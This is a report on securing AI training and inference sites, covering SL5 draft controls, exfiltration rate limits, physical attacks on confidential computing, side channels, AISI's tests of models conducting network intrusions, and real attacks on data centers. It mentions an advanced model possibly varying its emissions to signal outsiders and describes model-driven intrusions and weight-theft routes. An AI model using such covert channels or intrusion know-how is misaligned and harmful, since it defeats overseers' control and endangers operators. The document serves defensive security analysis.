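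Each enclave has to be in a single facility, and enclaves at different facilities can't connect directly over a network. Staff have to carry large transfers between them on encrypted storage devices. This conflicts with training one model across distant data centers, which requires the sites to exchange large amounts of data constantly. The draft's speculative alternative is to carry data between sites once a day to combine results, which could work for some kinds of training. If that proves impractical, SL5 would push developers towards putting an entire training run in one place. A single huge site is easier to isolate from a network, but also easier to find and a more attractive target for sabotage.

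#### The limit on outgoing data

The draft requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The limit should hold even if an intruder has defeated every other defence without being noticed. Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact rate open because it depends on the model's size and how long the operator wants a theft to take.

A simple calculation gives a sense of the effect. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Dividing by the speed of the connection gives the time needed to copy it:

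time = size in bits ÷ bits per second

The copy takes 80 seconds at 100 gigabits a second and about 93 days at one megabit a second. The times also depend on how many bytes each parameter occupies.

| Outgoing rate | Half a byte per parameter | One byte | Two bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 40 seconds | 80 seconds | 160 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 1.1 hours | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours |
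| 10 megabits a second | 4.6 days | 9.3 days | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 46 days | 93 days | 185 days |

A thief could halve the 93 days by compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter, usually with some loss of quality. But the site's legitimate output shares the connection. If a thief could use only a tenth of the capacity unnoticed, the one-byte copy would take about two and a half years, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. An operator with several enclaves that hold the same model would also have to consider their combined rate, since a thief with access to ten of them could copy a different part from each.

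The limit works only if the model is much larger than the output the developer needs. At roughly four bytes a token, one megabit a second carries about 31,000 tokens of plain text. That could supply about 600 people at once with 50 tokens a second each, which might be enough for a research team but is far too little for a popular chatbot. In 2024, some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. Thiergart and colleagues propose reducing the traffic by processing results inside the enclave, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves.

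A rate limit is less effective at protecting ideas. Someone could send out a 100-page description of a new training method, at about 250,000 bytes, in two seconds at one megabit a second. RAND makes a similar point about a model's architecture, which an engineer can remember. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying a storage device out of the building, so the operator still needs physical security.

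#### Buildings, staff and suppliers

The draft's building standards draw on the rules that US intelligence agencies apply to rooms for classified information. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. Visitors and staff enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, which prevents anyone from following an authorized person in. Guards must respond to alarms within five minutes where sensitive material is stored in the open, or 15 minutes where it is in approved containers.

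Electronic equipment emits faint signals that can reveal what it is processing, so the draft requires shielding against radio emissions and filtering of the power supply. The cabinets in a weight enclave need further shielding that reduces the power of escaping signals by a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues raise the possibility that an advanced AI model could deliberately vary these emissions to communicate with someone outside.

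Many of these rules were written for offices and small secure rooms. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how far the rules should apply to the shared power, cooling and fire systems of a large data center. They also ask whether certification by a company's own security chief, which the draft allows, is sufficient.

The draft sorts employees into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. The company repeats their background checks every 13 months, and those of staff at the lowest level every 18 months. Two people must approve important operations on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough against a foreign intelligence service, and suggest it may need the government's help.

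The developer also has to keep an inventory of its suppliers, assess them continuously and pass its security requirements down to their subcontractors. It has to test a sample of chips before accepting them and inspect important hardware for signs of tampering. Training data from outside also counts as a supply and has to stay in a separate area until software has screened it for hidden attacks, with people reviewing doubtful cases. According to the draft, no existing software can do this screening reliably against a sophisticated attacker.

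### Which measures depend on secrecy

None of the draft's controls relies on hiding the site's address, but some would be less effective if an attacker knew the interior layout or the suppliers.

| Measures | Do they rely on a secret address, layout or supplier list? | What publication could still reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network and enclaves | No | Which building holds the weights |
| Limit on outgoing data | No | How long a theft would take |
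| Chip security | No | Which known flaws to try |
| Buildings, guards and alarms | Partly, on the layout | Positions of sensors and routes of guards |
| Vetting and escorts | No | Whom to bribe or threaten, if it names staff |
| Supplier controls | Partly, on the supplier list | Which smaller company to attack first |

The limit on outgoing data is the clearest case of a defence that works even when attackers know all about it. A thief who reads that a site allows one megabit a second learns that the theft will take months, but he can't make the connection faster. Shielding also still works when attackers know how thick it is.

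An intruder who knows where the guards and alarm sensors are can plan a route around them. A good operator will assume that former employees and contractors already know the layout, but publishing it would reveal it to people who have never worked at the site.

SP 800-53 gives some weight to keeping suppliers secret. It recommends buying from several sources partly because this can make it harder for adversaries to "identify and target the supply chain". RAND describes how thieves reached the retailer Target's payment data by first breaking into its heating and air conditioning contractor. A list of a training site's maintenance contractors would give an attacker similar opportunities. Naming the chipmakers would help an attacker much less, since only a few companies sell chips for frontier training and outsiders can often guess which one supplied a site.

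The standards clearly call for operators to keep documents describing their security confidential. Under SP 800-53, buyers should set rules for protecting such documents, and the test results of more sensitive systems should get stronger protection. Under RAND's SL4 list, the developer designates which details of the system protecting its weights are sensitive. These provisions support keeping security plans and test reports out of a public registry. They also support caution about collecting them in a restricted registry, because the official storing them would need to protect them about as well as the developer does.

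### Standards for other training sites

Most operators will not build to SL5, at least not soon. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published a gap analysis of the standards operators already use, including SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. It considered the simple case of a data center that has one owner and one tenant and only trains frontier models. It concluded that the standards are sound for the environments they were written for, but were not designed for AI training.

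Besides the missing inspection points between AI chips, the analysis found that the standards lack agreed terms for AI-specific assets and incidents, such as checkpoint corruption. They also rarely require enough protection against leaking electronic signals, except at classified sites.

The analysis also describes how isolating part of a training cluster during an attack can stop the whole run and leave very expensive chips idle, whereas an office can disconnect a suspicious computer with little disruption. Operators therefore have a financial reason to hesitate. The think tank recommends writing response plans for events such as the theft of model weights and the manipulation of training data, and adding to existing high-security controls until a dedicated standard exists.

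Given these findings, if a registry entry recorded only that a site complied with ISO/IEC 27001, a regulator would know that the operator managed security in an organised way but not that it protected its checkpoints. Certification may be even less informative at rented sites such as Colossus 1, where neither the owner of the chips nor the tenant controls all of the security.

Guo and Tomlinson, in their draft for NIST, describe rented computing as a three-way "trust dilemma". Users want to keep their data private from the operator, the model's owner wants to protect its weights, and the operator worries about malicious code from tenants. Shared chips create further risks. For instance, if a chip does not clear its memory after a job, the next tenant may be able to read the previous tenant's data.

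Their draft recommends confidential computing and "zero trust", which means continually checking every user, device and program, including those already inside the network. It also recommends detailed logs of who uses the data and models, and human approval before a model goes into service. A zero-trust system is designed on the assumption that an intruder may already be inside, so its security does not rely on hiding the address or the network's design. However, the logs may reveal a great deal about the site's work and would need protection too.

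Guo and Tomlinson deliberately cover only the computing environment, leaving the site's perimeter, buildings, power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff to a related project. RAND's list left out sabotage, and Thiergart and colleagues let the operator decide whether its building needs to resist sabotage as well as theft. Published guidance therefore covers physical attacks least, though they are the threat for which a site's address matters most. These documents don't rely on secret addresses, which is good evidence that secrecy isn't needed to prevent theft, but weaker evidence that it isn't needed to prevent physical attacks.

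NIST published the draft on 27 July 2026 and accepted comments until 25 September. Private companies do not have to follow it, but the law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), notes that earlier NIST publications became conditions of government contracts and expects that this one could too. Federal agencies might then receive documents about how their contractors protect AI sites, even if the government never set up a registry.

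The European standards body ETSI has also published a specification, TS 104 033, for the computing platforms that host AI, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026). It prohibits remote access to the most powerful administrator accounts, requires platforms to support the recovery of training after an attack, and recommends that shared chips keep their users' work separate. It also provides for a "model bill of materials", a verifiable record of how a developer built and trained a model. This record would help investigators detect tampering with the model, but parts of it could also interest a competitor.

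### A secure design for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a type of SL5 facility for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. The design divides the facility into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would mathematically verify that the most critical components behave as specified.

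RAND's researchers believe that such facilities can be built today with proven technology. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unachievable. The two judgements are compatible because the new design avoids many of the difficulties by doing much less. It has limited outside connections, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

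These restrictions would suit training poorly. A training site changes the weights at every step and regularly saves new copies, while an inference facility can leave them unchanged. Developers also need to revise their software, bring in large amounts of data and send technicians to replace equipment, which fails often in large runs.

A secure inference facility would also not protect copies of the model left at the training site, where a thief could still steal them. The developer would have to move the finished model to the new facility securely and then delete or isolate the old checkpoints.

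### What levels do developers meet today?

Public documents show the upper limit of developers' security more clearly than its actual level. In mid-2024, RAND said that SL5 was not yet possible and that many organisations, not only frontier developers, already had many of the measures it listed, especially at the lower levels. That assessment is more than two years old and too general to show whether a particular company had reached SL2 or SL3.

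The SL5 Standard provides newer, indirect evidence. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still treated SL5 as a goal for 2028 or 2029. They thank senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, for contributing, though this does not necessarily imply endorsement. If a major developer had already reached SL5, these contributors would probably have known, and the draft would have been less likely to treat basic chip features as unfinished. It is therefore fairly safe to assume that frontier training sites remain below SL5, though the draft does not establish how far below.

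An outsider can't easily tell how secure a training site is. Satellite images may show a fence, but not who can read the model weights or whether the storage network is isolated. A company's own statement is useful but hard to check, since the company will reasonably refuse to publish the evidence. A trusted auditor could inspect the site and report only a grade, as McKernon and colleagues' proposal would allow.

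Auditors would first need more precise criteria. RAND describes its lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and its experts disagreed about what SL3 and higher levels require. Two competent auditors could therefore give the same site different grades. The SL5 draft is more precise, but it covers only part of the highest level and doesn't help an auditor distinguish SL2 from SL3.

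Construction schedules make rapid improvement unlikely. Thiergart and colleagues warn that developers cannot add the necessary buildings and chip features at short notice, and that chipmakers must include security features before they finalise a design. Many of the sites that will be largest in 2028 are already under construction. If their plans omit these measures, their owners may have to choose between expensive rebuilding and training the most valuable models at sites that fall short of SL5.

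## Laboratory tests of attacks on AI hardware and networks

RAND's experts disagreed widely about physical break-ins, and they scored attacks using their judgement rather than experiments. Since 2025, researchers have tested how much a thief gains from physical access to a server and how much of a network intrusion an AI model can carry out by itself.

An intruder working over the internet has to get past every layer of software between them and the model weights. Someone inside the building can also attach equipment to a server, but how much they gain depends on how well the chips protect their data from physical attacks.

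### Confidential computing and attestation

A processor normally has to decrypt data before working on it, so anyone who controls the operating system can read the data from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by encrypting the memory of a protected area, known as a secure enclave or trusted execution environment, with keys that the operating system never receives.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how confidential computing works on an AI server. An Intel feature called TDX protects the part of the job that runs on the main processor, and Nvidia's Confidential Computing extends the protection to the AI chips. Data also stays encrypted on the links between them. Together, these measures protect the model's weights, users' questions and the model's answers.

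A remote customer can't see whether a machine has these protections switched on, so the machine produces an attestation, a signed statement of what hardware and software it is running. The customer's computer checks the signature before sending anything secret. A developer could, for example, store its weights in encrypted form and release the decryption key only to machines that pass the check. But anyone who obtains the key that signs the attestations can make a machine with no protection pass.

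### Three attacks on protected servers

Two academic teams announced three attacks on these protections in autumn 2025. The team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and then TEE.fail, which works on newer servers. The one from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Each attack uses a small device that the attacker fits to a server's memory.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Servers affected | What the researchers obtained |
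|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel, with older DDR4 memory | Keys that sign attestations |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel and AMD, with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD, with current DDR5 memory | Attestation keys and other secret keys |

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier research had put the cost of equipment for such attacks at around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts. They took attestation keys from Intel machines that had every available security update, then ran AI software without protection while still passing Nvidia's attestation check.

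Goodin (2025), in the Ars Technica article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reported that the TEE.fail attack takes about three minutes and that one version of the device fits in a briefcase. The attacker doesn't have to reconnect the device afterwards. KU Leuven warned that Battering RAM leaves no trace and named data center maintenance staff among those who might have the necessary access.

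The chipmakers did not dispute the findings but said their products were never meant to stop such attacks. Intel declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities and advised customers to check how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix for TEE.fail. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls reduce the risk.

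A fix would be difficult in any case. Processor makers chose a faster, weaker form of encryption because servers now hold so much memory, and according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change this in existing processors. AMD did issue updates for a different flaw, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though an attacker needs physical access to exploit it.

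Some companies have claimed that confidential computing gives more protection than chipmakers promise in their small print. Goodin found that Nvidia itself had claimed protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers". If a registry lists a site as using confidential computing, regulators should therefore not assume that the site's weights are safe from a dishonest technician.

#### From a test bench to a training site

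The researchers worked on their own equipment, with no guards or alarms and as much time as they wanted. TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, so an intruder at a training site would need both a way into the server's software and a few minutes alone with the server. Goodin notes that the largest cloud companies have extremely strong physical security, which makes such an attack much harder.

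Some tampering would be easy to notice during training because it would slow the whole run. But hardware fails so often that a technician working on an open server would not look out of place. The laboratory results are therefore most worrying as evidence of the threat from insiders, who can find the building without a registry.

An outsider may not need to enter the data center. Chuang and colleagues showed that someone with a stolen attestation key can make a different computer appear trustworthy. A thief could buy a server, extract its key in private and then pose as a secure machine. If a developer sent weights to any machine with a valid attestation, the thief could receive them.

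Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers, told Goodin that a user cannot tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement". Some services have responded by checking a machine's location or accepting only processors that they know to be in secure buildings. These checks require a list matching each processor to a site. In this case, recording the hardware's location helps protect the weights, but the developer or cloud company can keep the list without publishing it.

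#### Attacks by software alone

Attackers can sometimes defeat hardware protection without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used only software to obtain the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor. A team at the University of Toronto Mississauga took over a whole computer in under 20 seconds through a flaw affecting an Nvidia workstation card. Neither experiment involved a frontier training cluster.

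Chipmakers treat software attacks as their responsibility. *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, for example, describes a flaw that an attacker with administrative privileges could exploit on some newer AMD processors, and AMD has released or scheduled fixes. A site that installs such updates promptly is exposed for a limited time, but the weakness that TEE.fail exploits will last as long as the processors do.

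### Leakage through emissions and power use

A chip's electrical activity varies with the numbers it is processing, so measuring its power use or radio emissions may reveal those numbers. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) tested this on Nvidia chips' tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in language models. They held a probe next to a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, and extracted weights from a two-layer neural network.

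The researchers also measured an RTX 4090, a powerful graphics card for home computers, while it ran a language model. From a metre away, through glass, they detected emissions that depended on the model's activity. They describe this part of their work as exploratory. Detecting a signal is much easier than recovering the model's billions of weights from it.

The attack would be even harder at a training site, where thousands of chips run side by side and their emissions overlap. The method also combines many measurements of the same weights, which change at every step of training. Finished models are an easier target because their weights stay fixed. Even then, an attacker would have to get within about a metre of the chip, unless the method's range were greatly extended. The shielding in the SL5 draft is designed to block such signals.

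A site's total power draw reveals less, but someone can measure it from farther away. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found in simulations that two or more power readings a second were usually enough to distinguish a large training run from other AI work. An annual electricity total or a capacity in megawatts doesn't show second-by-second changes in power draw, so a registry can publish either without revealing when a site is training.

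### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

The experiments on hardware required skilled researchers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied how far AI can replace that skill in attacks on networks. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI runs a model without human help and counts how many steps it completes.

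The institute first compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, allowing each attempt ten million tokens. GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. None finished the attack, although the best single run came fairly close, reaching step 22.

AISI also found that raising the allowance to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The person running the model needed no particular expertise for this, so an unskilled attacker could partly compensate by spending more money.

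Complete attacks followed within months.

| Model | Date of AISI's result | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models with similar scores. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier result of 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5, and the difference could easily be luck. Mythos Preview's improvement is less likely to be luck, because a model with a true success rate of 30% would complete six or more of ten attempts only about 5% of the time. The change from no complete attacks to several is clearer evidence of progress than any single score.

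AISI also tested the models on Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The newer Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The test is relevant to sabotage of a site's power and cooling, although AISI did not simulate a data center.

#### Cost and availability

A rising success rate does not prove that AI is already cheaper than a human expert. In *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley (2026) calculated from AISI's figures that a human expert would do the same job more cheaply, quickly and reliably at April 2026 prices. His comparison was a reasonable check on the excitement about Mythos Preview, but its result is sensitive to the success rate. If each attempt costs the same, a rise from 30% to 60% halves the average cost of a complete attack.

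Price may also matter less than availability. Few people can carry out a 32-step intrusion, and many of them would refuse to help a thief, while anyone with access to a capable model can start several copies at once. Developers can block some of this use while they control access to a model, but they lose that control once its weights are public. In July 2026, AISI reported that the best freely downloadable models trailed the frontier in cyber skills by less than in 2025, when the gap was six to ten months. The institute cautioned that this doesn't show whether such models will soon match Mythos Preview.

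#### What the simulation leaves out

The Last Ones begins after the attacker has gained a foothold in the network. It has no active defenders or defensive software, and it does not penalize a model for setting off alerts. A high score therefore does not mean that a model could compromise a well-defended network, although AI agents have also broken into real networks in 2026.

The missing alerts matter a lot when a model can try repeatedly. If a model succeeds 30% of the time and each attempt is independent, it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. If its first failure alerts someone who blocks further attempts, the chance stays at 30%. Quick detection therefore helps an operator much more than one would infer from AISI's completion rates.

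A company's office network also differs from a training cluster. A cluster cut off from outside networks might give an attacker no foothold, and an attacker who took full control of it would still have to move terabytes of weights out. The tests are better evidence about sites that keep their weights on ordinary connected networks, which is probably more of the industry than the SL5 draft recommends.

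### Details that would shorten an attacker's preparation

WireTap and Battering RAM work on servers with DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on those with DDR5. If a registry listed the exact server model, a thief would know which device to build. That would save him time but not much money, since building all three devices costs only about $2,000. The manufacturers' names alone would help him very little, because TEE.fail defeated protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia.

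Firmware versions are more sensitive than hardware models. After a manufacturer fixes a flaw in its firmware, a site's version number shows whether the site has installed the update. Versions also go out of date within weeks, so a registry that developers update twice a year would often be wrong. An inspector can check the versions during a visit instead.

Interior layout matters because a physical attack targets particular machines. A site with 100,000 chips, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers, and an intruder with a few minutes can't search them all. Unlike an outline of the roofs, a floor plan that marks the machines holding finished models or encryption keys would show the intruder where to go.

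A network diagram would also spare a remote attacker some reconnaissance, but AISI's results suggest that this advantage is shrinking. Models can increasingly explore a network on their own, and the cost falls as they improve. They can't physically search a locked hall for the right cabinet, so keeping a floor plan secret should remain useful for longer than keeping a network diagram secret.

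## Recorded attacks on data centers and thefts from AI companies

The few publicly known cases give some idea of which targets attackers choose and how they find them. Laboratory tests show only what an attacker could do to a server or a simulated network. Most physical attacks targeted commercial cloud sites, which run software for many customers, and none is known to have hit a site where a developer was training a frontier model. The people who stole AI secrets were usually employees, contractors or intruders working over a network.

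### The strikes on Amazon in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, Iran attacked two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with Shahed 136 drones, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was also damaged. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any conflict.

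Amazon said the Iranian strikes on its data centers damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that firefighting caused water damage in some places (quoted in Associated Press, *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters*, 2026). Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into at least three zones with separate power and cooling, so the others can take over if one fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the UAE region lost two of its three zones at once. Banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service had trouble.

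Luck is enough to explain why Iran hit buildings in two different zones, even if it didn't know which buildings belonged to which zone. If an attacker picks two buildings at random from three equally large zones, the two will be in different zones at least two-thirds of the time.

The damage lasted much longer than the first reports suggested. In early March, the Associated Press described the disruption as localized and limited. In mid-September, *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that Amazon's sites in both countries were still offline. Two days later, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that some customers' data was permanently lost.

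A developer that lost a training site for six months would fall far behind even if it kept every checkpoint, unless it had enough spare chips elsewhere. Storing copies at another site would protect the checkpoints from being lost, but each copy gives thieves another target.

#### What Iran needed to know

Iran needed the coordinates of a building and a weapon that could reach it. Knowing about the guards, fences and alarms would not have helped, because they were there to keep out intruders. Nor did Iran need a floor plan, because much of the equipment that keeps a data center running is outside. Kahn reported that Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said knocking out some of the chillers can take a whole site offline. Satellite images usually show where the chillers are.

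Iran has not revealed how it found the sites. Amazon doesn't normally disclose how many data centers it operates, but Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told the Associated Press that buildings of this size are hard to hide. Withholding such details did not prevent the strikes. It may have kept Iran from finding other sites, but outsiders cannot check this.

The Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, said they attacked the Bahrain site because Amazon hosted work for the US military there. Amazon declined to comment on that claim. Kahn notes that the military does use Amazon's cloud, including to run Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence work, but he found no confirmation that the strikes affected it. According to Tom's Hardware, Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said that classified government work stays in facilities inside the United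 States, although he thought the strikes might have affected some contractors' data.

Iran may therefore have attacked the site because of work that was never done there. A public record of tenants would help an attacker avoid such mistakes, which is a reason to treat tenants' names as more sensitive than addresses. The record could also protect a wrongly suspected building, but no operator would want to depend on that.

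The Bahrain strike might not have been deliberate. Amazon said a drone had landed near the site, and RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike. Just Security considered it unclear whether Iran had aimed at the data center and narrowly missed. An attacker who causes damage by accident may prefer to claim it was intentional.

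Later attacks leave less doubt about Iran's intentions. The Bridge Chronicle's *Amazon’s Bahrain Data Centers Hit by Recent Iranian Military Strikes* cites a Financial Times report of further damage to several Amazon facilities in Bahrain. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported that in July the Revolutionary Guards said they had hit Amazon's central data infrastructure there, this time with cruise missiles.

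OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show* describes how Bloomberg checked the July claim. An Iranian news agency had published detailed satellite pictures of two damaged sites, in the towns of Zallaq and Askar. Bloomberg found damage at both sites in less detailed images from the European Space Agency, but could not tell from them how serious it was. Amazon again declined to comment.

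Amazon's silence after the strikes may have been more useful than any secrecy about the address. An attacker who doesn't know whether a site still works can't easily decide whether to hit it again. A public registry that required operators to report promptly how much of their capacity was running would give attackers that information. Publishing capacity once a year, or suspending updates during a war, would avoid most of this problem.

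### Iran's target lists and Stargate UAE

Iran soon began to announce its targets in advance. Desmarais (2026) reported on 12 March that Tasnim, a news agency with ties to the Revolutionary Guards, had listed about 30 places in the Middle East as "enemy technology infrastructure". The list covered assets of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Nvidia, IBM and Palantir. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, counted 29 sites in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE (cited in Small Wars Journal, 2026). At the end of March, the Guards named 18 companies that they said had helped plan and monitor US strikes. G42, an Emirati AI firm, appeared to be the only one from outside the United States, according to Capacity (2026).

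The threats extended to the companies' regional offices, whose addresses are easy to find because customers and job applicants need them. A registry of training sites would have helped little with most entries on such a list. But the lists show that an attacker can compile and publish his own directory of targets for sympathisers, whatever governments decide about public registries.

On 3 April, Iran threatened a specific AI site for the first time. An officer of the Revolutionary Guards released a video with satellite images of Stargate UAE, a complex under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners. According to Small Wars Journal, he said Iran would strike it if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants. The caption read "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google".

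*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, cites two people familiar with the project who confirmed that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, a location that "was not publicly known". If so, Iran learned the location even though it had been kept from the public. The base hosts US troops and Iran attacked it repeatedly during the war, so Iranian intelligence had good reason to watch the area. It may have noticed the construction in satellite images, or someone who worked on the project may have disclosed the location.

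Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* now tracks the same project using satellite images and describes two partly built buildings. It is unclear whether independent researchers had located the site before Iran published its video. If they had, Iran could have used their work, and the case would be weaker evidence of its intelligence services' abilities.

The UAE appears to be looking to dispersal and physical defenses, rather than secrecy, to protect its data centers. The Straits Times reports that the original plan was for a five-gigawatt campus covering ten square miles, of which Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt. Four sources said the project would now probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials are also considering missile interceptors, blast-resistant concrete, spare power and cooling systems, and underground buildings, and might put the most sensitive government data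 inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

Spreading the project out would limit what one strike could destroy. It would also make keeping the addresses secret more useful, since small or underground buildings are easier to overlook than a ten-square-mile campus in a flat desert.

*Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reported on 30 November that Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top security official, had threatened to attack US-linked data centers in the Middle East if the United States resumed its strikes. Rezaei predicted the "greatest economic crisis of the century". IBTimes UK's *Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century* notes that he didn't name a site.

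Stephen N R (2026) pointed out in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* that Rezaei gave no evidence that Iran could do so much damage. The Gulf states have shown that they can intercept missiles and drones, and about half of the world's data center market is expected to be in the United States by 2030. Still, the sites in the region are expensive enough for Iran to use threats against them as leverage, and it can make investors nervous without naming a specific site.

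The Gulf cases do not count as attacks on frontier training. Amazon's damaged sites were serving ordinary cloud customers. Stargate UAE is an AI site, but Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said its purpose is to connect Emirati agencies and companies to advanced models, which is inference rather than training. A site of that size could also train models once it is finished.

### Threats from individuals

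#### The plot in Virginia

In 2021, Seth Pendley, a Texan without the resources of a state like Iran, planned to blow up an Amazon data center in Ashburn, Virginia. According to the US Department of Justice, a member of the public alerted the FBI that January to his posts on a militia website. Pendley then told an informant that he wanted to use plastic explosives against Amazon's data centers and believed that this would shut down about 70% of the internet. He also hoped to disrupt the FBI and the CIA, which he thought used the servers.

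Pendley sent the informant a list of data center addresses and later showed him a hand-drawn map with routes to and from the Ashburn site. The informant introduced him to an undercover FBI employee posing as an explosives dealer. Agents arrested Pendley in April after he collected devices that could not explode. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison.

The Justice Department did not explain in its announcements where Pendley got the addresses. WikiLeaks had published a leaked list of Amazon's sites in 2018, which he may or may not have used. He could find a building and plan a route without much difficulty, but he lacked explosives, and his search for them brought him into contact with the FBI.

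Pendley was also wrong to think that destroying one building would shut down most of the internet, because cloud companies keep spare capacity elsewhere. A prominent official ranking might attract attackers as badly informed as he was.

#### The shooting in Indianapolis

Local disputes over data centers have also led to violence. Cook's article describes protests spreading across the United States over their effects on nearby communities. In April 2026, according to local and national news reports, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a proposed data center in his district. Nobody was hurt, but Gibson found a note at his door that read "No data centers".

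The attacker needed to know Gibson's position on the project and where he lived. His position was public because councils debate planning applications in public. A registry of data centers would not contain a councillor's home address, although a carelessly compiled one might name site managers or the officials who approved an entry. Residents would lose very little if the registry left out people's names, since a department's contact details serve the same purpose.

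The shooting is weak evidence for hiding the sites themselves, because residents learn about a proposed data center from planning notices and later see the building. Secrecy might make them angrier if they discovered the project only after officials had approved it.

### Linwei Ding and Google's computing secrets

An employee committed the best-documented theft from an AI company. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the systems that run its AI data centers. US prosecutors charged him in 2024, and a San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

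According to the indictment, Ding copied information from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He did this for about a year, starting in May 2022. Prosecutors counted more than 500 files in the first indictment. During the same period, he became chief technology officer of one Chinese AI company and founded another. Prosecutors also said that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States to make it look as though he was at work when he was in China.

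Ding took designs for Google's AI chips and for the software that makes thousands of them work together as a supercomputer. The files could help a competitor build a better training site, but prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights.

He already had access to the files, so he did not need a public record of where Google's data centers were. The files he took were also far more detailed than anything a regulator would normally want in a registry. The case does support the fear that detailed technical records are worth stealing, and it therefore supports the advice to keep them out of government files unless officials have a clear use for them.

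Google did not discover the uploads until around the end of 2023, more than a year after they began. The SL5 draft's limit on outgoing data would probably not have stopped such small files. Restricting who could read the files and checking what employees uploaded would have been more likely to work.

### Unauthorized access to companies and their models

In 2024, the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff about the breach but did not tell the public because no customer information had been stolen and they believed the hacker was a private individual.

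Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a small group in a private online forum had begun using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. The group reportedly used one member's access through a contractor and guessed the model's online location from how Anthropic had named earlier models. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

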